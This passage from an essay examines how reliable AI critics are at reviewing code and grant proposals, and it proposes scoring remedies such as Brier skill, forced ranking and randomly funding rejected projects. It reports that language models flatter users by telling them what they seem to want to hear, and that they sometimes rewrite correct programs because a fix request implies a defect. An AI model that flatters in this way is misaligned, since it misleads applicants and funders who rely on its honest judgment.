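The model reviewing its own work found the most errors and rejected the most answers, but its gain of six points could easily be luck. A more selective reviewer from another company found fewer errors and produced a clear gain of 12 points. Rejecting fewer answers did not always help more, since the weakest reviewer accepted almost everything and changed no final answer. The gap between the two better reviewers was too small to be sure of with 100 problems.

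The same model's 18 false rejections did little harm only because the author mostly ignored them. The author changed its answer in three cases, and all three became wrong. If it had accepted all 18 rejections and each answer had become wrong, the final score would have been 43, worse than with no review. Human authors are often less free to ignore a reviewer. A journal author has to answer every point, and an applicant gets no chance to reply if the funder believes the critic. Tanveer suggests choosing reviewers more for how often their objections are right than for how many errors they detect.

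Nobody can test a grant proposal in a simulator, so there are no comparable rates for the critics that funders use. Hamroun's models judged published articles harshly. They may have had the same tendency as the code reviewers, or the articles may have needed improvement.

### Critics that are too kind

Other AI critics are too lenient. Alharbi's models were too generous to weak papers, and the forecasters in the replication contest seem to have expected too many successes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a study in which Doddapaneni and colleagues damaged 2,400 answers and had five models grade them. On average, the models missed the drop in quality more than half the time.

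Flattery is one possible reason. Song, citing Sharma and colleagues, notes that language models adjust their answers to what the user seems to prefer, and an applicant who submits a draft usually hopes to hear that it is good. The same tendency can also produce pessimism. Farrag suggests that models may change correct programs because a request to find and fix a defect implies that there is one. If so, a founder who asks "Is my idea promising?" and an investor who asks "What is wrong with this idea?" could get opposite answers about the same company from the same model. A funder can easily check for this by submitting each proposal several times with differently worded requests and comparing the forecasts.

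The training text may also push models towards optimism. Sungmin Lee (2026) argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that models learn from a literature in which experiments nearly always work. In one comparison that Lee cites, 96% of standard psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Lee also cites a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations about fluids. It found that 93% of the articles claimed to beat the traditional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak comparison. A critic that had learned from those articles might encourage an applicant to try something that had failed elsewhere without the failure being published.

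This is the hot stove effect in reverse, since the missing cases here are failures. It is still a hypothesis. Lee proposes to test it by having models forecast the results of several hundred completed clinical trials from what was known at the start, but reports no results. Published text also includes many explicit statements about failure. Lee cites one, that over 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials are never approved. A model could therefore know the base rate and either be too hopeful about the details of a particular plan or predict failure for everything.

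A funder can't assume that its critic is too harsh or too generous. The direction of the bias may depend on the model, the request and the field, and a correction that suits one critic would make another worse. Raising every forecast by ten points to offset pessimism would lead a funder to waste more money if its critic was already too generous.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to report each critic's improvement on the base rate instead of its raw score. The usual formula is

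**skill = 1 − Brier score ÷ b(1 − b)**

where b is the base rate. A critic gets 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for doing as well as the base rate, and a negative number for doing worse. The table applies this to the three critics, along with two other remedies: forcing each critic to name its best 20 proposals, and counting the value of following its forecasts when a success gains 20 and a failure loses 1.

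| Critic | Skill | Expected successes in its best 20 | Value of following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 10% | 0 | 2 | 110 |
| B: 40% or 2.5% | 0.25 | 8 | 148 |
| C: always 0% | −0.11 | 2 | 0 |

The skill score shows that C is worse than a critic who only knows the base rate. But the funder still needs about 144 settled cases to tell C from A, because the skill score just divides the same noisy scores by a constant. Calculating it also requires the base rate of the whole pool, which the funder can't get from funded projects alone.

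Forced ranking exposes a blanket pessimist faster. C gives every proposal the same forecast, so it has to choose its best 20 at random, and it obviously can't tell them apart. But a critic can't use a ranking to say that none of the proposals is good enough, or that all of them are. A critic that dislikes novelty can also rank every unusual proposal last, as Berg's managers might have done. Comparisons can also introduce errors. When Mahmud showed models both designs in a pair and asked which one was correct, most did better than when judging each design alone, but Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer in 20 of the 114 pairs when the order was reversed. One design in each pair was known to be correct, which a funder comparing two proposals can't assume.

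For individual criticisms, a funder can deduct points for false alarms. If a real flaw earns g points and a false alarm costs h, a critic does best by reporting a flaw only when the chance that it is real exceeds

**h ÷ (g + h)**

If the penalty for a false alarm is three times the reward for a real flaw, the critic can expect a better score by keeping quiet about any flaw it considers less than 75% likely. It would then not mention a problem that has a 40% chance of ruining the project, which the applicant would surely want to hear about. A heavy penalty would also favour critics like Tanveer's weakest reviewer, which rejected no correct answers because it rejected hardly anything. Asking the critic for a probability with each flaw, and scoring those probabilities, removes the need to choose a penalty. For outright verdicts, Mahmud recommends reporting missed faults and false rejections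 separately. Both approaches require someone to establish which flaws were real, which is feasible for a dataset but not for a claim that a rejected project would have failed.

Scoring critics by value corrects the indifference to missed successes, but it can reward blanket optimism. A cannot tell proposals apart, yet it gets 110, about three-quarters of B's total. Chance also has a large effect when successes are rare and valuable. If each of the 80 proposals that B rejects has a 2.5% chance of success, four or more will succeed in about one round in seven, and in those rounds funding everything beats following B. Value also depends only on which side of the 4.8% line a forecast falls, so a forecast of 5% gets the same credit as one of 95%. A funder would do better to report value alongside the Brier score than to replace the Brier score with it.

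Funding a few rejected projects at random would show how such projects turn out, which none of these remedies does. If a funder does this with 5% of its rejections, each project it funds this way counts as 20 rejected projects in the critic's record.

Funding a few rejected proposals at random works well as a test of critic C. A funder that rejects all 100 proposals on C's advice and then funds five at random has a 42% chance of seeing at least one success, which is enough to refute C's forecast of zero. Over five such rounds, the chance rises to 93%. The test also pays for itself, since a random proposal from this pool is worth 1.1 units on average.

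Funding rejected projects at random is a slow way to check a critic whose low forecasts are nearly right, as the earlier example with eight extra grants showed. If the funder carries out four of B's 80 rejections, all four fail about 90% of the time, and B's estimated Brier score is then near 0.05. If one succeeds, it counts as 20 successes and the estimate rises to about 0.24. The estimates average out to the true score of 0.0675 over many rounds, but a single round is weak evidence. Even ten rounds would include only 40 randomly funded projects and, on average, one success, so small funders would have to pool their results.

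The loss from funding rejected proposals at random depends on whether the grants use extra money or come out of the existing budget. Each of B's rejected proposals loses about half a unit on average, so four extra grants would reduce the funder's 148 units by 2. If the budget allows only 20 grants in total, the four random ones displace four of B's favourites, and the loss is about 31 units, or a fifth of the value. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off in learning generally, where whatever protects good options from early rejection also keeps bad ones going for longer. A funder could reduce the loss by funding a rejected team only up to its first milestone. For the hospital-robot project, that would mean funding a few weeks' work to find out whether the team could get a dataset with enough tampered readings, which was the first thing the AI tool said the project lacked.
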